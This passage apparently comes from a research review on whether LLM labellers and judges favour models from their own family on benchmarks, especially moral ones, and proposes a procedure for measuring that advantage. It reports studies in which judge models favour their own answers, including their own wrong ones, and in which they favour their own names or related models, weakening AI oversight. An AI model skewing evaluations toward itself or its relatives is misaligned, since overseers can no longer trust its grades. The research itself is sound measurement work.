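Changing the scenario writer tests whether models do better on situations written by their own family. The labelling rule has to stay the same, or the swap changes two things at once. *SemVerBench* (2026) can keep the rule fixed because its subject is software rather than morals. Its questions are about which versions of a package satisfy a constraint, and two programs compute the answers, so no model supplies a label. No model did significantly better on the 60 items from its own family than on the 120 from other families. Gemini did worse on its own family's items, scoring 70.0% against 83.9% on the others. With so few items, though, the 95% interval on a gap like this is about 12 points either way, so the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

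The nearest equivalent for moral items is to give every writer's scenarios to one labeller with the same prompt, preferably a labeller from a different model family than any of the writers or candidates.

Models from several families also need to answer the scenarios, because one candidate's scores can't separate a family advantage from differences in how hard each generator's data is. *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), which tests whether AI agents find and solve problems unprompted, used GPT-5 as the only candidate in its comparison of data generators. GPT-5 had a retrieval score of 0.951 on data from GPT-5-mini, 0.882 on data from GPT-4.1 and 0.564 on data from Claude Sonnet 4. The lower score on Claude's data could reflect a large family advantage, but that data may also have been harder, and a Claude candidate might have scored low on it too. Each set had only 53 samples.

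The evidence closest to value judgements suggests that the family of the model writing the questions has little effect. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) had models write questions intended to draw out social bias, on attributes such as sex, and found that models did not give significantly more biased answers to questions from their own family. However, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that models had distinct styles and favourite topics when writing scenarios about conflicts between values, so it split the writing among Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. This adds variety, but about two thirds of the scenarios still come from the Claude family.

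### Human labels and the full cross

Human annotators don't belong to any candidate's model family, so they can replace the outside family in the comparison of G and H. Their labels also show whether people tend to agree with the labeller or its rival. To compare two existing sets of labels, people need to label only the items on which the sets disagree, which would be 90 out of 1,000 if D is 0.09. A small random sample of the other items is worth adding, because the two models may agree on an answer that most people reject.

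Annotators may use a chatbot, however, in which case the "human" labels also come from a model family. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, discarded and replaced about 12% of the story morals they had collected from people because they were too similar to model-written ones. They acknowledge that this filter may also remove morals written by people who happen to think like a model, making people and models look more different than they are. When they repeated their similarity comparisons with the discarded morals included, the direction and significance of the results did not change.

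A full cross scores every candidate against every labeller. This can require few model calls when the verdicts are one word. If ten models each answer the same 1,000 items once, each model's answers can serve as labels for the other nine, so 10,000 answers are enough to compare every pair. The resulting table is symmetric, so a model's strictness as a labeller and its ability as a candidate are both measured by how often it agrees with the other models. A full cross takes more computation when labelling needs its own prompt, when each labeller needs several runs, or when judges must read written answers.

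They rise further when every labeller also writes its own items. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had models write questions with reference answers in computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people think or want). In most versions of the test, ten models answered questions written by six. The project produced 16,669 questions and 170,580 graded responses.

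Even a cross this large can confound the effects of writing and labelling, because each model wrote and labelled a different set of questions. The paper's measure of family advantage is a column contrast, so a family that writes easy questions appears to favour itself. Double-centring the same table would fix this. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the open-ended responses, about 22% of the total, although Gemini models were among both the writers and the candidates.

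### Separating the writing from the labelling

If a model scores well on a benchmark it created, the items or the labels might suit it. Two studies held one of these fixed while changing the other, though neither used moral items.

In their translation study, Xu and colleagues also tested writing and grading separately, using the same three models. For writing, each model wrote 200 source texts per translation direction, all three models translated them, and a separate automatic metric scored the translations. Even if the metric is biased towards one translator, the bias should largely cancel because the same metric scores all three test sets. For grading, the models graded translations of human-written texts.

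The table shows results from these two tests and the combined test described earlier, for translation into English. As before, the figures are differences in average rank, and a more negative number means more self-preference.

| What the model supplied | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source texts only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Grades only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
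| Both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because every model showed a larger bias when it both wrote and graded than when it only wrote. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed a larger bias when they only graded than when they did both. The grading-only test used different texts, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the others. Only Claude's results clearly look like compounding.

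The study also found a reason not to request an item and its answer together. When Gemini wrote a Bemba text along with a reference translation, its average error score was 2.73, compared with 8.49 when it wrote only the text. Models apparently choose texts they can translate well. A model that writes a dilemma and its label in one step might similarly choose situations it finds clear-cut, though the study did not test this.

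These biases may differ in size on moral benchmarks, which are mostly in English. Nearly all of the bias disappeared when the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara. On open-ended chat prompts, Gemini's bias shrank from −0.39 in Bemba to −0.02 in English, and Claude's from −0.18 to about zero. GPT-4.1's hardly changed, from −0.22 to −0.21.

*Silencer*, by Yuan and colleagues, separates the labels from the questions more directly. Seven models each generated a benchmark in mathematics and another in language understanding. Self-bias, the difference between the two accuracy ratios described earlier, averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Yuan and colleagues then changed one ingredient of the human benchmark at a time:

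| What came from the tested model | What stayed fixed | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Human questions and labels | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Questions | Wording and labels from o3-mini, in place of humans | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Labels | Human questions in their original wording | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Labels account for 67% of the sum of the three effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The three effects add up to more than the total bias, so they must overlap. The figures for questions also depend on o3-mini, an OpenAI model, and two of the seven tested models were OpenAI's GPTs.

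The label effect is large partly because each model was scored against its own labels. Yuan and colleagues prove that this must raise accuracy on average. Write pᵢ(y) for the probability that model i gives answer y to an item. Two independent answers from model i agree with probability Σ pᵢ(y)², while an answer from i agrees with one from j with probability Σ pᵢ(y)pⱼ(y). Averaged over T models, with each model also counted among its own possible labellers in the second average, the first exceeds the second by

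(1/2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y [pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y)]².

A sum of squares is never negative, and this one is zero only if all the models have identical answer probabilities. A positive average label effect was therefore almost guaranteed and is not evidence of a family advantage. Measuring that advantage would require the same swap with the label generators' siblings as candidates, such as GPT-4o mini scored against GPT-4o's labels.

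In both studies, the labels or grades mattered more than the choice of items. A builder who can make only one swap should therefore replace the labeller rather than the scenario writer.

### A labeller swap on human values

To produce the story morals, people and models read summaries of 14 novels in 14 languages and wrote a short lesson for each. Wu and Piper wanted to know which values these lessons expressed. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash separately label 588 human-written and 392 model-written morals for the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including security, benevolence and power.

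GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 35.9% of the human morals, while Gemini found none in only 4.8%. Because people wrote these morals, the gap reflects GPT-4o's stricter labelling, not a family advantage. The two labellers still agreed on 85.3% of the individual yes-or-no labels. Under both, model-written morals expressed values more often than human ones, and Wu and Piper report that the order of the human-model differences held. Some individual values were exceptions. For example, GPT-4o's morals expressed achievement less often than human morals under GPT-4o's labels, but more often under Gemini's.

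Adding up the published percentages gives the average number of values per moral:

| Labeller | Human morals | GPT-4o's morals | Gemini's morals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 1.74 | 1.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.41 | 2.91 | 2.82 |

The human morals come from neither labeller's family, so comparing the models' morals with them helps separate favouritism from overall strictness. Gemini's morals lead the human ones by about 0.4 values per moral under either labeller. GPT-4o's morals lead by 0.91 under GPT-4o but only 0.50 under Gemini. In the additive model, this is an advantage of about 0.4 for GPT-4o's own output and almost none for Gemini's. Another plausible explanation is that GPT-4o writes the most explicit morals and a strict labeller separates explicit morals from vague ones more sharply. A strict labeller from a third family would help decide between these explanations. If there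 is an advantage, it is also unclear whether it is self-preference or a family advantage, because the paper's main text names GPT-4o as the labeller while an appendix names o4-mini, another OpenAI model.

### Blind relabelling by an outside family

The cheapest way to find D is to have a model from another family label the items without seeing the original labels. Two papers from November 2026 did this for Laya, a small model that sorts messages into categories, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. Qwen3.8-27B wrote the messages and their original labels. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) reports that the outside labeller agreed with the original labels on 96.5% of 1,065 items and disagreed on the other 37. *Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026) names the labeller as Gemma4-31B and reports agreement of 94.4% to 99.1% on five of the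 test sets. The two papers share their test sets, so they count as one result.

With D at 0.035, the swap could not move any candidate's score by more than 3.5 points. Laya's score fell by about one point, from 86.9% under Qwen's labels. Laya matched Qwen on about 60% of the disputed items and the outside labeller on about a third, so the formula for several options gives 0.035 × (0.60 − 0.33), or just under a point. Laya was trained on 2,818 examples with Qwen's labels, which makes it related to Qwen and could explain why it agreed with Qwen more often. But Qwen's labels may also have been right more often, and one candidate isn't enough to show which explanation is correct.

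Models will probably disagree more often on moral benchmarks than on the support tickets. Pairs of models disagreed on about 10% of Madur's scenarios and on 23% to 37% of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's Reddit dilemmas. The support tickets were also unusually clear, because they included only items on which two Qwen runs agreed. This filter removed more than half of the items about urgency. As Khan and L point out, such a filter removes hard but valid items and can't remove errors that Qwen makes consistently. On a moral benchmark it would remove many of the items that could reveal a family advantage, so the outside labeller should label the items before any filtering.

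### How many disputed items, and a procedure

If the two candidates side with different labellers on a share s of the disputed items, detecting a difference of p₁ − p₂ at the usual 5% level, with an 80% chance of success, takes about

7.85 × s / (p₁ − p₂)²

disputed items. The table assumes s = 0.5 and D = 0.09.

| p₁ − p₂ | Change in the gap between candidates | Disputed items needed | Total items needed |
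|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.4 points | about 45 | about 500 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 points | about 100 | about 1,100 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 points | about 390 | about 4,300 |

A builder can then proceed as follows:

1. Run the original labeller on every item again with the same prompt. The share of labels that change shows how much disagreement to expect from noise alone.
2. Have a model from another family label every item blind, before any filtering. If possible, choose a family with no candidates in the test. Calculate D.
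3. Double D. If the result is smaller than any gap that matters between candidates, report it and stop.
4. Take the stored answers of at least one sibling of the original labeller and several unrelated candidates, leaving out the labeller itself. Calculate how often each sides with the original labeller on the disputed items.
5. Check the number of disputed items. About 45 are enough for a difference of 0.3 in those shares, but a difference of 0.2 needs about 100. With fewer, add items before treating a null result as reassuring.
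6. Add a third labeller that is unrelated to the sibling, and swap it with the outside labeller as a control.
7. Ask people to label the disputed items and a random sample of the rest.
8. If the sibling still stands out, run the full cross to estimate each family's advantage. If a model wrote the scenarios, repeat the test with scenarios from another family's writer, using the same labellers and prompts.

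## What explains agreement within a family

A full cross can show that GPT candidates match a GPT labeller more often than their ability and the labeller's strictness predict, but not why. The reason matters to a benchmark builder. If the GPT models give better answers, there may be nothing to fix, but if they all share an unusual threshold for calling something "wrong", a clearer prompt might remove the advantage.

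Researchers have tested several explanations, almost entirely on judges that grade written answers in maths, code, medicine and general chat. None of the experiments in this section used moral items, and many looked at models judging their own output rather than that of another model in the same family. An explanation that holds for judges may therefore not apply to labels that exist before any candidate model answers.

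### Better answers

A strong model should often prefer its own answer, because its own answer is often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated deserved from undeserved preference by using maths problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and short programs, whose answers can be checked. Eleven open-weight models judged their own answers against those of the same seven other models. Models that were better at the task preferred their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82. On maths problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, the largest Qwen2.5 model was correct in 96.6% of the cases where it chose its own.

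That figure does not rule out self-preference, because a judge that voted for itself every time would also be correct nearly always if its own answers were nearly always right. Self-preference is easier to see when the judge got the problem wrong and the other model got it right. In these cases, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time on maths and 73% on knowledge questions, although it preferred itself in only 55% and 52% of all comparisons. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they did make one on maths or knowledge questions, they were more likely to vote for it.

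Chat answers have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team, used a panel of three models from outside the tested families: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. It measures self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them. This correction can reverse a conclusion. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, it gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, while the Llama model gave it 50.0% and the panel gave it 54.5%. By this measure Qwen slightly underrated itself, although comparing only the two models' judgments would suggest mild favouritism.

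To check the panel, the researchers had people compare 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The panel gave the larger model a win rate of 66%, and the people gave it 63%. The panel and the people agreed on 74% of individual pairs. With those win rates, chance alone would produce agreement on about 54%, so kappa is only about 0.43. The panel seems good enough for estimating an average but much less reliable for judging any single item.

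The two papers appear to disagree about large models. In *Beyond the Surface*, self-preference shrank from 41.7 points for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. A formula from Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, shows how both findings can be true. Let *a* be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better, *u* the rate at which it prefers its own answer when that answer is worse, and *m* the rate at which it does so when its answer is better. Then

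average bias = (1 − *a*)*u* − *a*(1 − *m*).

A hypothetical strong judge with *a* = 0.9, *u* = 0.86 and *m* = 0.97 has an average bias of 0.086 − 0.027, or about 6 points. A weak judge whose answer is better only 20% of the time, and which votes by flipping a coin, has an average bias of 0.40 − 0.10, or 30 points. The strong judge rarely votes against its own mistakes, but its average bias is much lower because it makes so few of them.

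On a benchmark with fixed labels, the ability term already accounts for each model's general quality. Any remaining agreement within a family could come from a skill that its models share and other models lack, such as noticing when a promise was conditional. Human labels on the disputed items would give some evidence of whether the family has such a skill.

### An unsure judge

The coin-flipping judge above has no preference for itself, but it votes for its own wrong answers half the time, so a study that counted those votes as self-preference would report a rate of 50%. Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for this. They take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer, according to an answer key or an outside panel, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer anyway. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's answer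 to the same question, also worse than the reference, and record the probability that the judge votes for that one. The question is equally hard both times, so the difference between the two probabilities is the extra support the judge gives its own bad answers.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier experimental designs with this control, covering 37,448 comparisons. The control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had given its own wrong answers to knowledge questions an average probability of 35.5%, of which 0.3 percentage points remained after the control.

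The effect persisted in some cases. On the knowledge questions, seven of eleven judges still significantly favoured their own wrong answers, and the larger models had the largest remaining preferences: 23.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B and 19.3 for Qwen2.5-72B. These estimates come from only 58 and 50 wrong answers, because good models give few wrong answers. On questions that test truthfulness, all three judges still had a preference of 9 to 12 points.

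The 89.6% reduction is in a raw measure on which a coin flip scores 50 points, so most of what the control removes is that chance score. It would be a mistake to apply the same discount to a family advantage measured another way, such as the 6.7-point average lift that Awuni and colleagues found. The control also matches answers by whether they were better or worse than the reference, not by which model wrote them. If the substitute answer comes from the judge's own family, the control cancels out a preference for the whole family along with the uncertainty.

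Uncertainty alone can't easily explain the results of a more recent study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). Eight current models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed it. (The difference from a neutral judge's ranking would be nearer 1.07, because the other seven also favoured their own answers.) A judge that ranked at random would put its own answer in the middle of the list on average, which would raise a weak model's answers and lower a strong one's. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, including the models with the best answers, so guessing can't be the whole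 explanation.

Reasoning for longer might help an unsure judge, but the evidence is mixed. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges voted for their own mistakes less often when they reasoned at length before the verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit with the control in place, and Qwen models tended to favour themselves more after step-by-step reasoning.

A labeller never compares two answers, so this kind of guessing can't arise when the labels are fixed. But labellers are unsure about some items too. If the labeller answers those at random, it adds noise. If it uses a default, such as "not wrong" when an item gives few facts, and other models in its family share that default, they will agree with it on the items where models from other families are guessing. Repeating the labelling run separates the two cases, because only random answers change between runs.

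### Familiar wording

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. It gives high probabilities to text that resembles its own output. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri argued that self-preference arises because judges favour such text.

Awuni and colleagues measured this across families by calculating the average log-probability per token that the judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each answer. The average was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, so same-family text was about twice as predictable to the judge per token. When they added the difference in predictability between the two answers to their regression, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant.

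Awuni and colleagues warn against concluding that familiarity causes 61% of the favouritism, because coefficients in this type of regression can change when a variable is added, even if that variable is not part of the cause. Another factor, such as a shared standard for what makes a good answer, could make a related model's text both more predictable and more highly rated. Predictable text may also be clearer. A proper test would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same, but they did not run one. Their separate measure of style, based on how close two texts are in an embedding model, did not predict the verdicts at all.

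Rewriting experiments come closer to that test. In *Preference Leakage*, Li and colleagues had a third model rewrite answers to remove their style, formatting or wording while keeping the content. For a pair of models trained on GPT and Gemini output, the related judges' measured bias fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when style was removed, 9.8% when formatting was removed and 11.2% when wording was changed. For a Llama and Gemini pair, the bias started at 18.8% and never fell below 14.5%. *Beyond the Surface* also found a partial effect. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote all the answers in an "attractive" style, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference dropped from 18.7 to 7.2 points. A humorous style reduced Qwen2.5-7B's self-preference only from 8.4 to 5.9 points. Surface features therefore seem to matter a good deal, though more for some judges than others, but some bias remained after every rewrite. The content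 of the answers may account for the rest, or the rewriting may have left some style behind.

Chae and colleagues argue against familiarity as an explanation, based on their story-ingredient experiment. The models' selections differed enough that a simple classifier could identify, with 50.7% accuracy, which of the ten models had made a selection, against 10% by chance. A judge's own selections should therefore have been the most familiar to it, but judges did not reliably prefer them in the controlled ratings.

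This is good evidence against a preference for familiar choices. It is weaker evidence against a preference for familiar wording, because the sentences describing the ingredients came from the shared list and none of the models wrote them in the experiment. A preference for familiar choices is more relevant to moral labels.

### Recognising the author, or being told

One possible explanation is that a judge recognises its own answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), after finding that models better at recognising their own news summaries also preferred them more strongly. Much later work starts from that correlation. Pombal and colleagues also found a link between recognition and self-preference on tasks with yes-or-no criteria.

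GPT-4 showed no remaining self-preference when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same kinds of summaries used in the original setting. It gave its own inferior summaries a probability of 47% to 49%, which looks like indecision, and gave other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more. The GPT-4 samples were small, at 59 and 104 summaries.

A judge also seems able to favour a related model's answers without recognising them. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 to pick out answers from models trained on their own output. The judges favoured these answers, but when shown one answer at a time, they were right 41% to 53% of the time, about what guessing would give. A small classifier trained to sort the same three models' answers was 82.4% accurate, so the answers did carry clear traces of their origin.

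Telling a model who it is can change which model it favours. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models lists of good and bad words and asked them to put a model's name next to each. On its public website, GPT-4o paired its own name with the good words nearly every time. The preference disappeared through the developers' interface, where no hidden instruction tells the model what it is. Adding a line to the prompt with its true identity restored the preference, and GPT-4o then favoured GPT over Gemini on 94.3% of the words. A line saying that it was Gemini reduced this to 0.2%.

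Lehr and colleagues ruled out the simplest objection, that mentioning a name is enough to make a model favor it. Telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the effect, but telling it that it was "Kingo", a model that does not exist, did. The paper extends the work to assessments of job candidates and technology proposals, but its core evidence comes from pairing names with words, which is a very different task from grading.

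Real model names also carry reputations. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni et al., 2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each wrote ten short blog posts and then voted for the best post on each topic. Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time when no names were attached, but only 11.3% when the true names were. When its posts carried Claude's name, it chose them 51.4% of the time. Self-preference can't explain these results, but an association between Claude's name and better writing can. With only 30 posts, the percentages are imprecise, but the differences are large.

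In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues removed the names. They told each judge that a selection of story ingredients was "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", which was true half the time. They used pairs that the judge had earlier rated about equally. Selections described as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale, and actual authorship made no difference. All ten judges showed this preference, though GPT-5.5 mostly lowered its scores for work described as another model's, while Claude Opus 4.7 mostly raised its scores for work described as its own. In a repeat with research proposals, describing a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score.

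In the medical study, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.094 positions, when Ansari and colleagues attached the true model names to the answers for 200 questions. Most of the judges' bias was already present without the names. One possible reason the names did not increase it is that a judge can favor its own name only if it knows which name is its own. When Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the developers' interface, which version of Claude they were, both replied Claude 2.0. It is unknown whether the newer judges in the medical study misidentified themselves in this way.

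### Shared training

To test how much shared training matters, Li and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral-7B on answers written by GPT-4o and another on answers written by Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both then answered the same chat questions, and judges related to GPT-4o and Gemini to varying degrees compared the two copies' answers.

The result is reported as a preference leakage score, which measures how far a student model's win rate under the related judge exceeds its average win rate under both judges. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under the related judge and 40% under the other, its average is 50%, and its win rate under the related judge is 20% above that average. The score is the mean of this percentage for the two students. Because the score is relative, it can't be compared directly with an advantage in percentage points.

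| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| A model that had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo) | 2.8% |

In the inherited case, one Mistral model was trained on the judge's answers and a second was trained on the first model's answers. The judge still favoured the second model. The score was 22.3% when the second round of training used different questions, so the bias did not depend on training with particular questions.

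The order of the rows makes sense, with a higher score for direct descent than for a shared family name and a very low score for a more distant relation. But every row comes from one pair of students. In the main experiment, where the same model always judged and wrote the training data, scores for different pairs ranged from −0.1% to 27.9%, with almost no effect for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. That range is wider than the range across the whole table. The last row also used older and weaker judges, GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. If they were less able to tell the students apart, their win rates would be closer to 50% and the score would be smaller for that reason alone.

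Another comparison in the same paper is more relevant to labelling. Some students learned only from GPT-4o's or Gemini's choices between two answers, instead of from text those models wrote, and the leakage score dropped from 23.6% to 5.2%. Since a label is also a choice, this suggests that results from judges who read prose will overstate the leakage to expect with fixed labels. That inference is weak, though, because the judges in this experiment still read the students' prose. Li and colleagues also found the least leakage on maths questions and more on subjective ones such as writing, which suggests that moral items may show more leakage.

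*Beyond the Surface* ran a related experiment in reverse, making a Llama and a Qwen model more alike by training them on the same data. The greater similarity reduced self-preference, which was 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions their developers had tuned.

Shared training, unlike style or authorship, can affect a benchmark even when nobody reads anything the candidate wrote. Two models that learned from the same examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour may judge the dinner with the disliked dish the same way. An "unrelated" candidate that learned from the labeller's output will also match its labels more often, which raises the baseline and makes the family's advantage look smaller than it is. Pombal and colleagues point out that most models are probably related to some degree through such training, and that nobody has settled how to measure this.

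### Similarity beyond the family

If models in the same family agree because they are similar, then similar models from different families should also agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a similarity measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA).

Two accurate models often agree just because both are right. CAPA measures how much they agree beyond that. For a multiple-choice question, let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that the two models give to option o. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the sum of p₁(o) × p₂(o) over the options, averaged over all questions. This is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

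The expected agreement assumes that the models are independent and that each spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Write a₁ and a₂ for the average probability each gives to the correct option, and n for the number of options. If n is the same for every question,

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1),

and

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

It has the same form as kappa. Zero means the models agree no more than two independent models with the same accuracies would, and higher values mean they make the same mistakes.

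Goel and colleagues measured how similar models were by comparing their multiple-choice answers to 8,707 hard exam questions. The models then answered the same questions in free text, and nine judge models marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Some of this advantage is deserved, because accurate judges resemble accurate candidates, so the researchers also controlled for each candidate's true accuracy. The partial correlations between similarity and marks were then 0.35 to 0.65, and significant for all nine judges. They tended to be lower for the largest judges, at 0.35 to 0.45 for the 70-billion-parameter Llamas and the two biggest Qwens.

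In one of the paper's examples, a Qwen2.5-72B judge marked as correct 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human interviewers to favour people like themselves, but a shared mistake can produce it without any favouring. If the correct answer is B and both the judge and the candidate choose C, the judge marks the candidate right, as it would any other model that chose C. The same happens with a labeller, because its answers become the labels and models that give the same answers score higher. Of all the results from judges, this one therefore applies most directly to labelling.

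CAPA can't be used unchanged here, because a₁ and a₂ require a correct option. The human majority label can stand in for it, treated as a record of what people said rather than as the truth. Suppose two siblings each match this label on 80% of items with two options. Independent models would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the items. If the siblings agree on 90%, CAPA is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. If each sibling agrees on 80% of items with an unrelated model that matches the label equally often, CAPA for that pair is about 0.38. When one sibling differs from the majority label, the other also differs on that item 75% of the time, compared with 50% for the unrelated pair.

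Benchmark builders should be careful about saying that similarity to the labeller causes a high score on a fixed-label benchmark. If the labels come from sampled answers, the observed agreement in CAPA is the expected match rate, so it is circular to say that a model from the labeller's family scores well because it resembles the labeller. Similarity measured on other material, such as exam questions, would be informative. If it predicts which candidates match the moral labels, and knowing a candidate's family doesn't improve the prediction, builders should choose labellers by measured similarity, since a labeller from another company may be no more independent than one from the same family.

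### When the candidate only picks an option

If a GPT candidate and a Claude candidate both reply "not wrong" to the dinner scenario, they get the same score. Roytburg and colleagues' control swaps one model's answer for another's equivalent answer. With identical replies, it would show a preference of exactly zero on any benchmark scored this way, whoever supplied the labels. Authorship and style cannot affect the score, so a family advantage can come only from which options models from the labeler's family pick, and on which items.

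Chae and colleagues' story ingredients show how different the two kinds of test can be. Each model's selections were so recognisable that, if one had served as the answer key, that model's other selections would usually have matched it better than other models' did, giving the model a clear self-advantage. Blind ratings showed no self-advantage. So even if models show little or no bias as judges, the labels they produce may still favour them.

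Authorship can matter again if builders have the labeller review an item again after candidates disagree with its label, or show it the candidates' reasons before it settles on a final label. The labeller is then acting as a judge, so everything above about wording and names applies.

The remaining causes are shared dispositions and shared labelling conventions. A disposition is a tendency to see a case a certain way, such as giving loyalty a lot of weight. A convention is a rule for turning a judgement into a label, and it can produce a large family advantage without any moral disagreement. For example, the models in three families might all rank 100 acts in the same order from worst to best, but family A's models call the worst 50 "wrong", family B's the worst 60 and family C's the worst 70. Models in the same family then agree on all 100 acts, while A agrees with B on 90, B with C on 90,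 and A with C on 80. Average agreement is 100% within families and 86.7% between them, so the additive model gives a family advantage of 13.3 points, and using kappa doesn't remove it.

A builder can detect this by asking every model to rate how wrong each act is and comparing the rankings, which would be identical in this example. Including the same written definition of "wrong" in the prompt for labellers and candidates should also shrink an advantage that comes from thresholds. Value tags similarly need a fixed list of values with definitions, so that one family's "honesty" and another's "truthfulness" don't count as a disagreement.

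Models in the same family may also agree for reasons unrelated to ethics. They may share a tendency to favour whichever option comes first. Reversing the order of the options on half the items, separately for the labeller and the candidates, would expose this. The models may also have seen the same public dataset in training and learned its published labels. If so, they should agree less on newly written scenarios than on old ones.

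If a same-family advantage persists under a common definition, reversed options and new scenarios, it probably reflects a disposition the family shares. A benchmark builder can then sort the disputed items by what is at stake in them. If models from the labeller's family agree with it mostly on promises, for example, and hardly at all on harm, that pattern gives other researchers a specific claim about the family to test on their own items.

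## How large the advantage is on moral items with fixed answers

Shared dispositions and labelling conventions can raise a model's score on fixed moral labels from another model in its family, but nobody appears to have measured by how much. A direct test would score every model against every model's labels on moral items, with at least two models from each family. The published evidence is less direct and shows how much models agree with one another compared with people, and whether models from the same family resemble each other more than models from different families do.

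A higher score under model labels is easy to confuse with a same-family advantage. Suppose a benchmark builder replaces human labels with GPT labels and a GPT candidate's score rises by three points. If the Claude and Gemini candidates also gain three points, the GPT candidate has no same-family advantage. All the candidates agree more with the GPT labels than with the human labels.

### Models agree with models

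Machidon's 500 ETHICS items are split equally among five tasks, and each has two possible verdicts. Three people labelled every item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of the items, while pairs of these models agreed on 91.2%. If one of the models replaced the people as labeller, the other two would score about 2.6 points higher on average, even though the three come from different companies.

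The models also tend to depart from the human majority on the same items. Each departs on about 11.4% of items. Two such models agree on 91.2%, so they must both depart on about 7%. When one model departs from the majority, a model from another company therefore does the same about 61% of the time, compared with about 11% if their departures were independent. In one item, a man says he deserves his customer's recommendation because he sold the customer a nice truck. All the annotators found this reasonable, and none of the three models did. All three models would be wrong by the human labels, but if one of them supplied the labels, the other two would be right.

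The paper's kappas for model-human agreement can't be compared with its kappas for agreement among models, because the two sets imply different rates of chance agreement. Kappa is 0.849 to 0.857 between these models and the human majority but 0.815 among the models, which reverses the pattern in the percentages. The model-human values imply chance agreement of about 0.22, while the value among models implies about 0.52, as expected with two options. The model-human kappas apparently pool the differently named labels of all five tasks, which lowers the calculated chance agreement.

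The difference between models and people is much larger for reasons than for verdicts. When annotators or models judged an action wrong, they also chose one or more of ten principles, such as harm, truthfulness or promise-keeping. Machidon measured the overlap between two annotators or models as the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose. The table shows this overlap for two tasks, and ordinary agreement for two questions with a single answer. The frontier models are the three above. The Gemma group contains two of Google's open-weight Gemma models and two GaMS models, Slovene-focused descendants of Gemma.

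| Reasons compared | Frontier models with each other | Gemma group with each other | People with each other | People with models |
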